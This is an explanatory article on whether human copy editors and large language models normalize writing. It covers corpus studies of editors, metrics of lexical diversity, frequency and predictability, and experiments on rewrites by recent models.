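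Serbina, Bisiada and Neumann (2021), in *Linguistic profiles of translation manuscripts and edited translations*, analyzed 36 grammatical and lexical features together in an updated version of the same collection and in other German texts. The manuscripts and published translations had similar overall profiles, though some published translations were slightly closer to texts originally written in German. A few individual features did change. For example, the median share of finite verbs in the passive fell from 11.1% to 6.7%. The clearest changes were ones the client wanted, since the magazine had asked its translators to avoid jargon and the passive and to break up nested sentences, and its editors worked from a house style guide that called for simple language.

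Whether the shorter sentences count as normalization depends on which texts the translations are compared with. In Bisiada's comparison, the editors moved the translations toward the magazine's own articles. Serbina and her colleagues had no such articles in their sample and used shareholder letters, popular science, political essays and speeches instead. The median sentence in these texts was 19.3 words long. Editing shortened the translations' sentences from 18.8 words to 17.4, which moved them further from that median.

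### Comparing edited texts with their own drafts

Kruger's later study, *The effects of editorial intervention* (2017), left out translations and compared edited English texts with their unedited versions. It covered 208 texts from the same four kinds of writing as before. This time she found significant effects on explicitness, conventionality and simplicity.

According to Serbina and colleagues, Kruger found that editors prefer the explicit, non-redundant constructions associated with formal writing. This was clearest in popular writing, even though its readers expect a more informal style. That supports the register account, at least for human editors. But the editors also reduced the use of the most frequent three-word sequences, so the texts relied less on stock phrases while their grammar became more conventional.

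Kruger's two results are compatible because she asked different questions. In 2012 she looked for an effect that editing shared with translation, and editors could change a text a great deal without making it resemble a translation. In 2017 she asked only how edited texts differed from their drafts.

The method of comparison may matter too. Suppose one writer uses 10 contractions per thousand words and another uses 50, and an editor removes three per thousand from each. The average falls from 30 to 27. That drop is small compared with the difference of 40 between the writers, so comparing all the edited texts with all the unedited ones could miss it. Comparing each text with its own draft would show a drop of three in both cases. The 2012 corpus apparently contained matching drafts as well, but in that study Kruger compared whole subcorpora.

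Another possible reason for Bisiada's weaker results is that he studied translations. The translators had already made the texts conventional, with about a quarter as many unattested words as the German originals, so the editors had less to normalize. Serbina and her colleagues mention the difference between translations and original writing as a possible explanation, along with the difference between German and English.

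Kruger proposed that some of the supposed universals of translation might come from the editors who revised the translations. Bisiada's manuscripts are evidence against this for the features he measured, because the extra *dass* clauses and stock phrases were there before any editor at the magazine saw the texts. She may have been right about sentence length, though, because the editors shortened the translators' sentences, which had been longer than those in the German originals.

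### Editors and regional English

The few studies that compare drafts with edited texts give mixed evidence on whether editors hold back language change by removing new or local usages. Scholars of regional English have often assumed that they do.

In *Does editing matter?* (2019), Kruger, now publishing as Haidee Kotze, studied academic writing by users of Black and White South African English. She looked closely at modal verbs of possibility, such as "may", and at downtoners, words such as "slightly" that weaken a statement. With a few exceptions, editors left the Black South African patterns alone, but they sometimes changed the White South African ones toward British usage. The editing either left the distance between the two groups unchanged or increased it, so editors could normalize one group's writing toward British English without making the two groups more alike.

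Law's *The role of editorial intervention in ongoing language variation and change* (2019) compared drafts and edited texts from South Africa and Australia to see how editors treated the choice between forms like "the company's profits" and "the profits of the company". Editors largely accepted what authors had written. Law chose this feature partly because editors would be unlikely to target it, so her result is weak evidence of how they would treat a form as conspicuous as "needs washed". Her *Editors and world Englishes* (2024) notes that several recent studies have found editors less conservative and less consistent than scholars used to assume.

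### What copy editors are supposed to do

Copyediting has conventions that limit how much an editor changes. Pillière (2018), in *Imposing a Norm*, describes three levels of copyediting that publishers commonly use, although the definitions vary somewhat between publishers. A light copyedit generally corrects only indisputable grammatical mistakes. A medium one also corrects errors in syntax and usage and awkward phrasing, and a heavy one involves more rewriting. Pillière quotes Judith Butcher's handbook for copy editors, which defines the aim as removing obstacles between the reader and "what the author wants to convey".

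In a light edit of the car sentence, then, the editor would correct "untill" and leave "gallivanting" alone. They would change "needs washed" if they thought it was an indisputable mistake. Otherwise, they could leave it or ask the writer.

Copy editors don't always agree on what needs changing. In the 1970s five North American university presses each edited the same manuscript, *No Time for Houseplants*, and the results were published together as *One Book/Five Ways*. The manuscript's American author often wrote "which" where many American style guides recommend "that", as in "plants which produce rhizomes". Pillière found that the editors at Chicago and Texas mostly left "which" alone, while those at MIT and North Carolina changed it. These changes normalize the text toward a rule in style guides, but not necessarily toward what most people write. *The American Heritage Book of English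 Usage* acknowledges that this use of "which" is very common even in edited prose.

A writer who dislikes how one press edits may find a different approach at another. Two writers who use the same model are less likely to be edited differently, although different prompts may produce different edits.

Human editors also normalize, so some normalization in a model's edits doesn't show that the model is worse than a person. The comparison has to cover how much each changes the text, toward which reference, and whether the writer asked for it. Bisiada's corpus gives a rough idea of scale. The magazine's editors, following a style guide that called for simple language, cut the total length of the translations by about 2% and the average sentence length by about 7%. These figures come from one magazine and wouldn't apply to every text. A fairer test would give a copy editor and a model the same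 draft and instruction.

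## How can normalization be measured?

Any test of a copy editor against a model has to turn their edits into numbers, and the measures in common use test quite different things. The same edit can look like normalization on one measure and like its opposite on another. An invented sentence shows how:

> My aunt had a great appetite for gossip, her stories attracted great interest, and she had an outsized laugh.

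Suppose an editor who dislikes repetition sends it back like this:

> My aunt had an insatiable appetite for gossip, her stories attracted widespread interest, and she had a great laugh.

"Outsized" is the unusual word in the draft, because people seldom describe a laugh that way. The edit removes the word and some of its meaning, since an outsized laugh isn't necessarily loud.

### Are the new words more common?

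The most direct test of the simple hypothesis is to look up the words. A researcher aligns the draft with the edit, pairs each replaced word with its replacement, finds both in a named reference corpus and averages the change in the logarithm of their frequency:

mean change = (1/n) × Σ [log₁₀ f(new word) − log₁₀ f(old word)]

Here n is the number of pairs and f is a word's frequency in the corpus. A positive result means the replacements are more common there than the words they replaced. A result of +1 means they are ten times as common, using the geometric mean.

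Without the logarithm, a few extremely common words would dominate the result. Logarithms also fit the way people read. *SUBTLEX-UK* (Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) measured word frequencies in 201 million words of BBC subtitles. It points out that recognition times differ at least as much between words occurring 0.1 times and 1 time per million as between words occurring 1 and 10 times per million. It proposes the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words, which runs from about 1 for words like "proofread" to about 7 for words like "the".

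Their approximate values for the aunt sentence are:

| Draft | Edit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| great (6) | insatiable (3) | −3 |
| great (6) | widespread (4) | −2 |
| outsized (2) | great (6) | +4 |

"A" and "an" also change places, but their effects cancel out. The mean change is −0.33, so the new words are on average a little less than half as common on British television as the old ones. By this measure the editor made the sentence less conventional, even though it removed the rarest word in the draft. Because the mean alone doesn't show this, a study should also report what happened to the rare words separately.

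Words missing from the corpus need special treatment, because zero has no logarithm. Van Heuven and colleagues add one to every count:

Zipf = log₁₀ [(count + 1) / (201.336 + 0.159)] + 3

The two numbers in the denominator are the size of the corpus and the number of different words in it, both in millions. A word that never occurs gets a Zipf value of about 0.7. "Untill" would probably get this value too, since the researchers deleted anything that occurred in only one broadcast, mostly typing errors and similar junk. Correcting a misspelling to a word with a Zipf value of 5 would then add more than four points, a bigger change than any swap in the aunt sentence. Researchers therefore have to separate spelling corrections from other replacements before averaging.

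The choice of corpus can also change the score. According to *Frequency lists* by UCREL, a corpus research group at Lancaster University, "&" occurs 13 times per million words in the British National Corpus's imaginative writing and 187 times in its informative writing. "And" is very common in both, so an editor who replaced "&" with "and" would score about one point higher against the imaginative writing than against the informative writing.

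Small differences in what a corpus contains can also distort the counts. *Robust frequency lists* gives the example of "gastric", which appears near "emerge" in one British National Corpus list because the corpus contains a lot of medical text. The linguist Adam Kilgarriff called such words "whelks", because a text about whelks uses the word many times and other texts hardly ever do. One remedy is to count the texts that contain a word instead of its total uses. Kilgarriff's *BNC database and word frequency lists* gives both figures.

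The date of the corpus matters too, because recent web pages include writing that models have already edited. The British National Corpus 2014 is a safer reference. Its 100 million words date from 2007 to 2020, according to Lancaster University's *So…new dictionary sheds light on frequency of words in British English*.

Even with a good corpus, this method works only for edits that swap one word for another. It gives no score to a word that the editor deleted, and a heavily rewritten sentence may contain no clear pairs of original and replacement words. It also cannot detect an unusual combination of words, such as "needs washed".

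### Is the vocabulary more varied?

Measuring lexical diversity requires no reference corpus. The type-token ratio that Toral used is V/N, where V is the number of different words and N is the total number of words. The aunt sentence has 17 different words out of 19 before editing and 18 out of 19 afterward, so the ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.95.

The ratio of distinct words to total words usually falls as a text gets longer, because the writer keeps reusing words like "the". Shortening a text therefore tends to raise the ratio, even if the editor adds no new words. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2024) found that the language models it tested tended to shorten paragraphs, one of them by 25%. To reduce the effect of length, a researcher can compare samples of equal length or use a measure that depends less on it.

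One such measure is MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. The software reads from the first word and keeps a running type-token ratio. When the ratio falls to 0.72, it closes the segment and starts again from the next word. After reaching the end, with any leftover counted as part of a segment, it repeats the process backward. *PSI-Bench (2026)*, a study of simulated patients with depression, gives the formula as

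MTLD = ½ × (N/F₁ + N/F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of segments in the two passes. A 240-word text with four segments forward and five backward scores ½ × (60 + 48) = 54, meaning that the writer goes about 54 words before repetition pulls the ratio down to the threshold. The result is unstable for short texts, and *PSI-Bench* uses it only for those with at least 100 words.

Yule's K measures repetition directly:

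K = 10,000 × [Σ r²Vᵣ − N] / N²

Vᵣ is the number of words that occur exactly r times. K is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same word, so a lower K means a more varied vocabulary. In the aunt sentence, K falls from 111 to 55 because "had" and "great" both occur twice in the draft, but only "had" does in the edit. One sentence is much too short for a meaningful K, but the example shows the arithmetic. Some researchers invert the scale. *Lost in Translation (2019)*, for example, reports Yule's I, which rises with diversity.

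K depends mostly on the most frequent words. In a 1,000-word text, a word that occurs 60 times adds about 35 to the score, and a word that occurs twice adds 0.02. An editor can therefore lower K considerably by cutting "the" and "I", without changing the writer's more distinctive words.

Honoré's R depends instead on the words a writer uses only once:

R = 100 × ln N / (1 − V₁/V)

Suppose a 240-word text has 140 different words, 105 of which occur once. Its score on Honoré's R is about 2,190. If an editor takes ten words that occur twice and replaces the second use of each with a new synonym, R rises by 50%, to about 3,290, while the type-token ratio rises by only 7%. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity? (2025)* treats diversity as having several dimensions, including the number of different words and how evenly a writer uses them. Because the same edit can look drastic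 or modest depending on the measure, a study should name the one it used when it reports that diversity rose or fell.

None of these measures can establish normalization on its own. If an editor replaced each distinct word with a more common one, and never used the same replacement for two different words, all four scores would stay the same.

### Is the text easier to predict?

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. If a language model gives token t a probability P after the tokens before it, then

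surprisal(t) = −log₂ P(t | earlier tokens)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of ten. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

An edit can introduce a rarer word and still make the text more predictable, if the resulting phrase is more conventional. Suppose an editor changes "great appetite" to "insatiable appetite" in a sentence that begins "My aunt had". In this made-up example, a model gives "great" a probability of 1/64 and then "appetite" 1/128, so the pair has a surprisal of 6 + 7 = 13 bits. "Insatiable" is rarer, with a probability of 1/512, but "appetite" often follows it and so has a probability of 1/2. The new pair has a surprisal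 of 9 + 1 = 10 bits, and the perplexity over the two words falls from about 91 to 32.

Perplexity also falls when an editor fixes mistakes. If correcting "untill" lowers the surprisal of one token in a 20-token sentence from 15 bits to 3, the average falls by 0.6 bits and the perplexity by about a third. Few writers would object to that correction, so a fairer baseline than the original draft is a copy in which a person has corrected only the errors.

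A harder problem is that the scoring model may favor the same wording as the editor. If both learned from similar texts, or if one is a version of the other, an edit may look predictable because it resembles what models write, whether or not it resembles what people write. Van Nuenen scored edits with GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates the chatbots he tested. This helps, but GPT-2 is only one reference. A better test would use several scoring models and apply them to human edits of the same drafts as well.

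With two scoring models, a researcher can also find out which variety of language an edit moved toward. Toral did something like this for translations, using models trained on sequences of parts of speech in the source language and the target language:

difference = PP(T, source-language model) − PP(T, target-language model)

PP is the perplexity of the translation T under each model. A high result means that the translation's grammar was unlike the source language and like the target language. To measure editing, one model could be trained on casual messages and the other on formal reports. If the perplexity under the casual model minus the perplexity under the formal model is higher for the edit than for the draft, the text has moved toward formal prose. Another advantage of using parts of speech is that spelling and vocabulary hardly affect the result.

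### How much of the text changed?

It also helps to know the size of an edit, whatever its direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word counts of two texts. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of the draft and the edit that consist of the word w, and M(w) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w)/M(w)]

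A word missing from one of the texts adds nothing to that text's sum. The result ranges from 0, when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no words in common. The aunt sentence and its edit score about 0.09. Wang and Spitz used the simpler Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. For the aunt sentence and its edit, this is 16/19, or 0.84.

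Both measures show how much of the vocabulary the editor replaced, but not whether the new words are more common. Neither changes if the editor only reorders the words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical.

Researchers often use embeddings to measure changes in meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. The researcher then calculates how close the lists are. The result depends on the embedding model. When Wang and Spitz compared paragraphs with the versions that one system, Flan-T5, produced, the average similarity was 0.75 with one embedding model and 0.97 with another.

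Researchers can also interpret the same kind of result differently. Van Nuenen and Abdulhai's team both used the embedding model MiniLM-L6-v2. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concluded that the rewriting mostly affected form rather than content. Abdulhai's team found that models' revisions shifted the embeddings of student essays further than the students' own revisions did, and interpreted this as a change in meaning. Neither conclusion follows from the embeddings alone, because a text's embedding can shift when only the style changes and can stay almost the same when the meaning changes.

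A small change in wording can reverse a claim, as an example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows. A student arguing that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A similarity score could easily be high because both clauses compare the technology's advantages and disadvantages, but the edited clause supports the opposite conclusion. To catch changes like this, somebody has to list the claims in the draft and check whether the edit preserves each one.

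### Have the writers become more alike?

Suppose three writers use 10, 20 and 60 contractions per thousand words, and three editors each revise all of their texts. The first editor removes eight contractions per thousand words from every text, the second changes a rate of x to 10 + 0.4x, and the third removes half of each writer's contractions.

| | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | Mean | Standard deviation | C ÷ A |
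|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 26.5 | 6 |
| Subtract 8 | 2 | 12 | 52 | 22 | 26.5 | 26 |
| 10 + 0.4x | 14 | 18 | 34 | 22 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Halve | 5 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 13.2 | 6 |

Subtracting 8 from each writer's rate and applying the rule 10 + 0.4x both lower the mean from 30 to 22, so averages alone cannot show which change occurred. Subtraction is a uniform shift, which preserves the gaps between writers. The rule is a form of compression because it shrinks every gap to two-fifths of its size. It raises rates below about 16.7 and lowers those above.

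Halving every writer's rate is harder to classify, because the absolute gaps shrink but C still uses six times as many contractions as A. When Kilgarriff compared how much word counts vary between documents, he noted that for many kinds of data the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises with the mean. An editor that makes a feature rarer in everyone's writing may therefore reduce its variance without making the writers more alike in relative terms. Kilgarriff divided the variance by the mean to make words of different frequency comparable, but that wouldn't fully solve the problem here, because halving every rate also halves this quotient. It is safer to report the ratio between writers' rates as well as the absolute spread.

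Levene's test is the usual statistical test for a change in spread. It replaces each value with its distance from its group's average and checks whether these distances are smaller in one group than in the other. In the drafts, the distances are 20, 10 and 30. They stay the same after subtraction but fall to 8, 4 and 12 under the rule 10 + 0.4x. Van Nuenen applied the test to 58 features of personal stories and their rewrites. The standard test treats the two sets as unrelated texts, so it ignores which rewrite came from which story. Many of the 58 features also overlap, so they aren't 58 separate pieces of evidence.

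Another approach is to test how often edited texts can be matched to their originals. Van Nuenen described each text by features such as word length and character patterns, then checked whether the original closest to each rewrite was its source. With 300 originals, guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. A low success rate means that editing removed much of what distinguished the texts on those features.

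A failed match doesn't necessarily mean that the writers have converged. After the subtraction in the table, B's edited text has a rate of 12, which is closer to A's draft than to B's own. Under the rule 10 + 0.4x, C's edited text has a rate of 34, which is closest to B's draft. Two of the three edited texts match their own drafts in both cases, although only the editor using 10 + 0.4x made the writers more alike. The researcher can tell the cases apart by adding the average loss of eight back to every edited text's rate before matching. All three texts then match their own drafts under subtraction, but still only two do under 10 + 0.4x.

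Studies often express the size of a shift as Cohen's d, the mean change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value of d depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. If it is the spread between texts, subtracting 8 gives a d of −0.3. If it is the spread of the changes, d has no finite value, because every text changed by the same amount. Van Nuenen used the spread between texts for features such as vocabulary and punctuation, and the spread of the changes for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. The two sets of results are therefore not on the same scale.

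### What a sound test would look like

A good experiment would start with drafts that people wrote without a model's help and compare each edited version with the original. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. To study idiolect, a researcher would also need several drafts from each writer. With a separate collection of unedited writing of the same kind, the researcher could also make Chesterman's other comparison.

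A fair test also needs human copy editors' versions of the same drafts, which van Nuenen's study lacks. Abdulhai and colleagues used the students' own second drafts, which show roughly how much people change when they revise. But students, unlike copy editors, are free to change the argument, so these drafts can't show whether a model edits more heavily than a professional would.

A study should test instructions ranging from a light edit to a full rewrite. Van Nuenen asked three models to improve each of 300 stories, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it, which produced 2,700 rewrites. He did not ask for a light edit. Abdulhai and colleagues used five instructions, including one for minimal edits and one for grammar alone. In their main comparison, the models also received an expert's feedback on the draft, which could concern its claims and evidence.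 Such feedback conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar, so the test they ran without it is a cleaner measure of light editing.

A model can produce a different edit each time, so every instruction needs several runs. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting three times for 50 stories and found that most features gave consistent results, although MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, was somewhat less reliable.

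Before anyone edits the drafts, the writers should tag each unusual form as deliberate or mistaken. In the car sentence from the introduction, a writer might tag "gallivanting" and "needs washed" as deliberate and "untill" as a mistake. The correction, the word swap and the formal version all fix the mistake, but the correction keeps both deliberate choices, the word swap keeps one and the formal version keeps neither. The writers should tag first because a writer who has already seen a polished version may decide that the original wording was a mistake.

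The researcher should also count how many ordinary words each editor replaced. An editor that changes 30% of the deliberate marked words but only 5% of the rest is replacing unusual wording in particular. If it changes 30% of both, the marked words were lost to heavy editing in general.

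## Do models replace unusual words with common ones?

Models usually don't replace unusual words with common ones, if "common" means frequent in general English. In most tests, they chose longer words, repeated words less and relied less on the most frequent words. But they also used fewer of the rarest words, and their rewrites were easier for another language model to predict. Most of this evidence describes whole texts, and the researchers didn't ask writers to mark their deliberate choices beforehand, so it is hard to tell how often a deliberately chosen word like "gallivanting" survives.

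### Three models rewriting personal stories

The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from van Nuenen's experiment with 300 first-person stories from the EmpathicStories collection. The stories averaged 244 words and included transcripts of oral histories, Reddit posts, and written recollections from a dataset called Hippocorpus. In March 2026 he had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every story under each of his three prompts.

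He measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve a story without changing its meaning, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. The table gives the average changes.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +53% |
| Lexical diversity (Honoré's R) | +33% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
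| Variety of three-character sequences | +3% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% |
| Repetition (Yule's K) | −20% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes is so large partly because the originals had few of them. Still, the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

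These results are close to the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts. Frequent words tend to be short, so replacing rare words with frequent ones should shorten the average word, but the average word got longer. The share of function words, which are the most frequent words in English, fell. The rise in diversity suggests that the models, like the editor of the aunt sentence, replaced repeated words with synonyms. That habit alone would raise MTLD and Honoré's R and lower Yule's K, so the 13 features aren't all independent findings.

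The evidence against the simple hypothesis is also indirect, because van Nuenen didn't look up how frequent the old and new words were. His closest measure is the share of text taken up by the 50 most frequent words, but he defines it in two ways. The main article uses the 50 most frequent words in each text, which makes it another measure of repetition, while the supplement uses the 50 most frequent in the whole corpus. The 11.5% fall in this share shows that the models used fewer common words only if he used the second definition.

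### Rarer words in more predictable phrases

One of the storytellers, a chief actuary, said of the profession that "you really develop some unique skills". Gemini, asked only to rewrite the story, wrote that the profession "naturally equips you with a highly specialized and unique skill set". Gemini's words are longer and some are rarer, but "equips you with" and "skill set" are stock phrases that would suit a job advertisement.

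Van Nuenen's perplexity scores suggest that the models widely replaced unusual words with common ones. The rewrites from all three models were easier for GPT-2, his scoring model, to predict than the originals, which had an average perplexity of 22.8. In the table comparing the models, the first three rows give the average size of the 13 changes as Cohen's d, ignoring direction, and the last three rows come from the "improve" prompt.

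| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when asked to improve | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Change when asked to rewrite | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| Change when asked to improve but preserve voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity of the rewrites | 17.7 | 20.7 | 21.8 |
| Rewrites matched to their originals | 14.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Features that varied less between texts | 60% | 78% | 74% |

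All three models increased lexical diversity but made the text more predictable, as measured by perplexity. Gemini increased diversity the most and lowered perplexity the least. GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity the most, although it made the smallest changes in style.

Some of the fall in perplexity probably comes from corrected mistakes. In the earlier invented example, correcting "untill" lowered surprisal by 12 bits. Gemini's fall from 22.8 to 21.8 is about 0.06 bits per token, or 19 bits over a 300-token story, so by this rough calculation two such corrections per story would account for all of it. Explaining GPT-5.4's fall would take about nine. The evidence that rewriting made the phrasing more predictable is therefore fairly good for GPT-5.4 and weak for Gemini.

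### Asking the model to preserve the voice

When van Nuenen asked the models only to rewrite the stories, all 13 features moved in the same direction as before and the average effect was slightly larger, so the word "improve" wasn't responsible for the changes. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to a large effect.

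The request limited additions more than it prevented losses. Emotion words and word length increased about 55% less than under the plain "improve" prompt, but first-person pronouns and function words declined only 10% to 15% less. The exception was contractions, which the models kept at about the original number on average. Lexical diversity still rose by 35%.

Under the voice-preserving prompt, Claude also produced one of the clearest examples of conventional phrasing. The writer had noticed that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash". The writer's "I became worried" and "I message them and ask them if they're okay" became "Something inside me shifted" and "So I reached out" in Claude's version. All the words in these phrases are common, so comparing word frequencies would barely reveal the edit, even though it replaced the writer's plain account with phrasing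 found in many inspirational stories.

### What register do the rewrites move toward?

If the register account is right, chatty drafts should gain formal words, and drafts already in formal prose should change less. Van Nuenen's comparison of kinds of story partly supports this. On average across the models, contractions fell sharply in the oral histories (d = −1.15), moderately in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and only slightly in the Hippocorpus recollections (−0.11), which had the fewest contractions to begin with.

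In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4 alone, the model removed contractions from the oral histories and added a few to the recollections. Van Nuenen suggests that the models may be moving texts toward a common register from both directions. But GPT-5.4 also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most, whereas a simple pull toward an average rate would have removed some.

The rewritten stories don't read much like reports or official letters either. They contain more dashes and emotion words than the originals, and formal reports seldom contain many of either. Claude's "Something inside me shifted" would be odd in an insurance document but ordinary in a magazine essay. The models seem to move personal stories toward polished published narrative, a narrower category than edited formal prose.

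The narrators also presented events differently. Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", became more frequent (d = +0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58). Clauses about actions and perceptions (−0.31) and causal connectives such as "because" (−0.47) became less frequent. The drop in causal connectives is evidence against explicitation, the hypothesis that editors spell out the connections between statements.

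Student essays show a few of the same changes. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns than the students did. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary than students did when revising their own essays. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between first and second drafts averaged 0.48 for models and was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 for students.

Van Nuenen's matching test also suggests that the models rewrote heavily. Claude's and Gemini's success rates were close to the 0.3% expected by chance, and even GPT-5.4's was only 14.3%. A second test with word-based features gave similar results, at 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%. The rewrites also differed less from one another than the originals did on most of the 58 features in his test of spread. For Claude, the voice-preserving prompt raised the share of features with reduced variance from 78% to 95%. Van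 Nuenen suggests that the instruction may draw the model's attention to voice and lead it to "correct" those features, but he calls this explanation speculative.

### Fewer of the commonest words and fewer of the rarest

Research on search engines has produced a more direct test of word frequency. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether search systems that match words favor text by people or by models. They had Llama 3, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, rewrite eight collections of documents, ranging from forum answers to academic papers, while keeping the meaning.

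They compared the originals and rewrites using Zipf's law, which describes how a word's frequency falls with its rank on a frequency list:

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α

Here r is the rank, f(r) is the frequency of the word at that rank, and α is the steepness of the fall. Huang and colleagues estimated α separately for the 2,000 most frequent words and for all the rarer ones. The results for three of the collections were:

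| Collection | Top 2,000: originals | Top 2,000: rewrites | Rarer words: originals | Rarer words: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
| SCIDOCS (academic papers) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.73 | 1.79 |

A lower α among the top 2,000 words means that usage is spread more evenly over them. The tenth most common word should occur about 134 times as often as the thousandth in the original forum answers, and about 80 times as often in the rewrites. Among rarer words, usage became less even. The word at rank 2,000 should occur about 44 times as often as the one at rank 20,000 in the originals, and about 71 times as often in the rewrites. So Llama 3 relied less on the most common words, but used rare words even less often than the original answers did.

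A second measure gave the same result. Inverse document frequency, or IDF, is higher for words that occur in fewer documents:

IDF = log [1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Huang and colleagues counted both in the human texts, even when scoring the rewrites. Within the core vocabulary, the rewrites used words that occur in fewer of the human documents, but outside it they used words that occur in more of them.

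The simple hypothesis is half right, because the models moved away from both ends of the frequency range. Among common words, they replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", and used "additionally" and "furthermore" more often. Among rare words, they used fewer technical terms such as "catalyzes" and "noncoding" and fewer emotional words such as "humiliated". The swaps among common words are the reverse of what the European Commission's editors did when they changed "facilitate" to "help". But those editors worked on stiff official documents, and the strongest shift in the Llama 3 experiment was in informal forum posts.

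Correcting misspellings would also remove some of the rarest entries from the list, which may be one reason α rose much more in the forum answers than in the other two collections. It can't easily explain the rise in HotpotQA, because Wikipedia articles have few misspellings. Llama 3 also didn't simply cut material there, since the rewrites were slightly longer than the originals.

A technical term that disappears isn't necessarily a marked choice. "Noncoding" is an ordinary word in genetics, and replacing it reduces precision more than it removes personality. Huang and colleagues also counted words over whole collections, so the study doesn't show what Llama 3 did with each rare word. Two other small models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, produced much the same pattern on three of the collections, but all three models are much weaker than those van Nuenen tested.

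### Different subjects, more similar vocabulary

A model can increase the number of different words used for each subject and still reduce the total across subjects. Suppose a set of recipes and a set of court reports each contain 1,000 different words, 200 of which appear in both, for a total of 1,800. If a model raises each set to 1,100 different words but 500 now appear in both, the total falls to 1,700.

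Wang and Spitz found this pattern in rewrites by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They collected 819 paragraphs from eight domains: literature, academic papers, encyclopedias, instruction manuals, news, social media, speeches and interviews. Most of the texts dated from before 2010. Four writing tools (Grammarly, Quillbot, Wordtune and Rephrase) and four language models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Vicuna-13b and Flan-T5 XL) rephrased every paragraph. ChatGPT increased the number of different words within domains but reduced it across the whole corpus. GPT-4 increased it both within domains and across the corpus, but much less across the corpus.

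Wang and Spitz concluded that the models were moving the texts toward their own default vocabulary. Shorter texts can't explain the pattern, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to shorten the paragraphs, which should also have reduced the number of different words within each domain. The other two models, Vicuna and Flan-T5, used fewer different words than the originals, and shortening may help explain that result. Three of the four writing tools also reduced the vocabulary, though less than those two models did.

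The experiment provides little evidence about light editing. The researchers prompted GPT-4, Vicuna and Flan-T5 to keep the meaning "but change the words", so they were asking for heavy replacement of vocabulary. They asked ChatGPT only for help rephrasing the paragraph. Grammarly, which is closer to a proofreader, kept most of the original wording, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.90 between its versions and the originals. The similarity was 0.71 for Wordtune and below 0.6 for everything else, including all four models. Those models were already dated when the study, *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

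### Words that models overuse

If models have a default vocabulary, many of its most noticeable words aren't common ones. The best-known example is "delve". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched for such words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get the share of abstracts that should have contained it in 2024, q. They then compared this with the actual share, p:

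excess ratio = p / q

excess gap = p − q

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. The gap between the actual and expected share of abstracts is better than this ratio at finding overused words that were already common. For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points.

Vocabulary had also changed suddenly during the COVID pandemic, but almost all the words that surged then were about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, almost all were style words. Kobak and colleagues counted 379 of them, and two-thirds were verbs.

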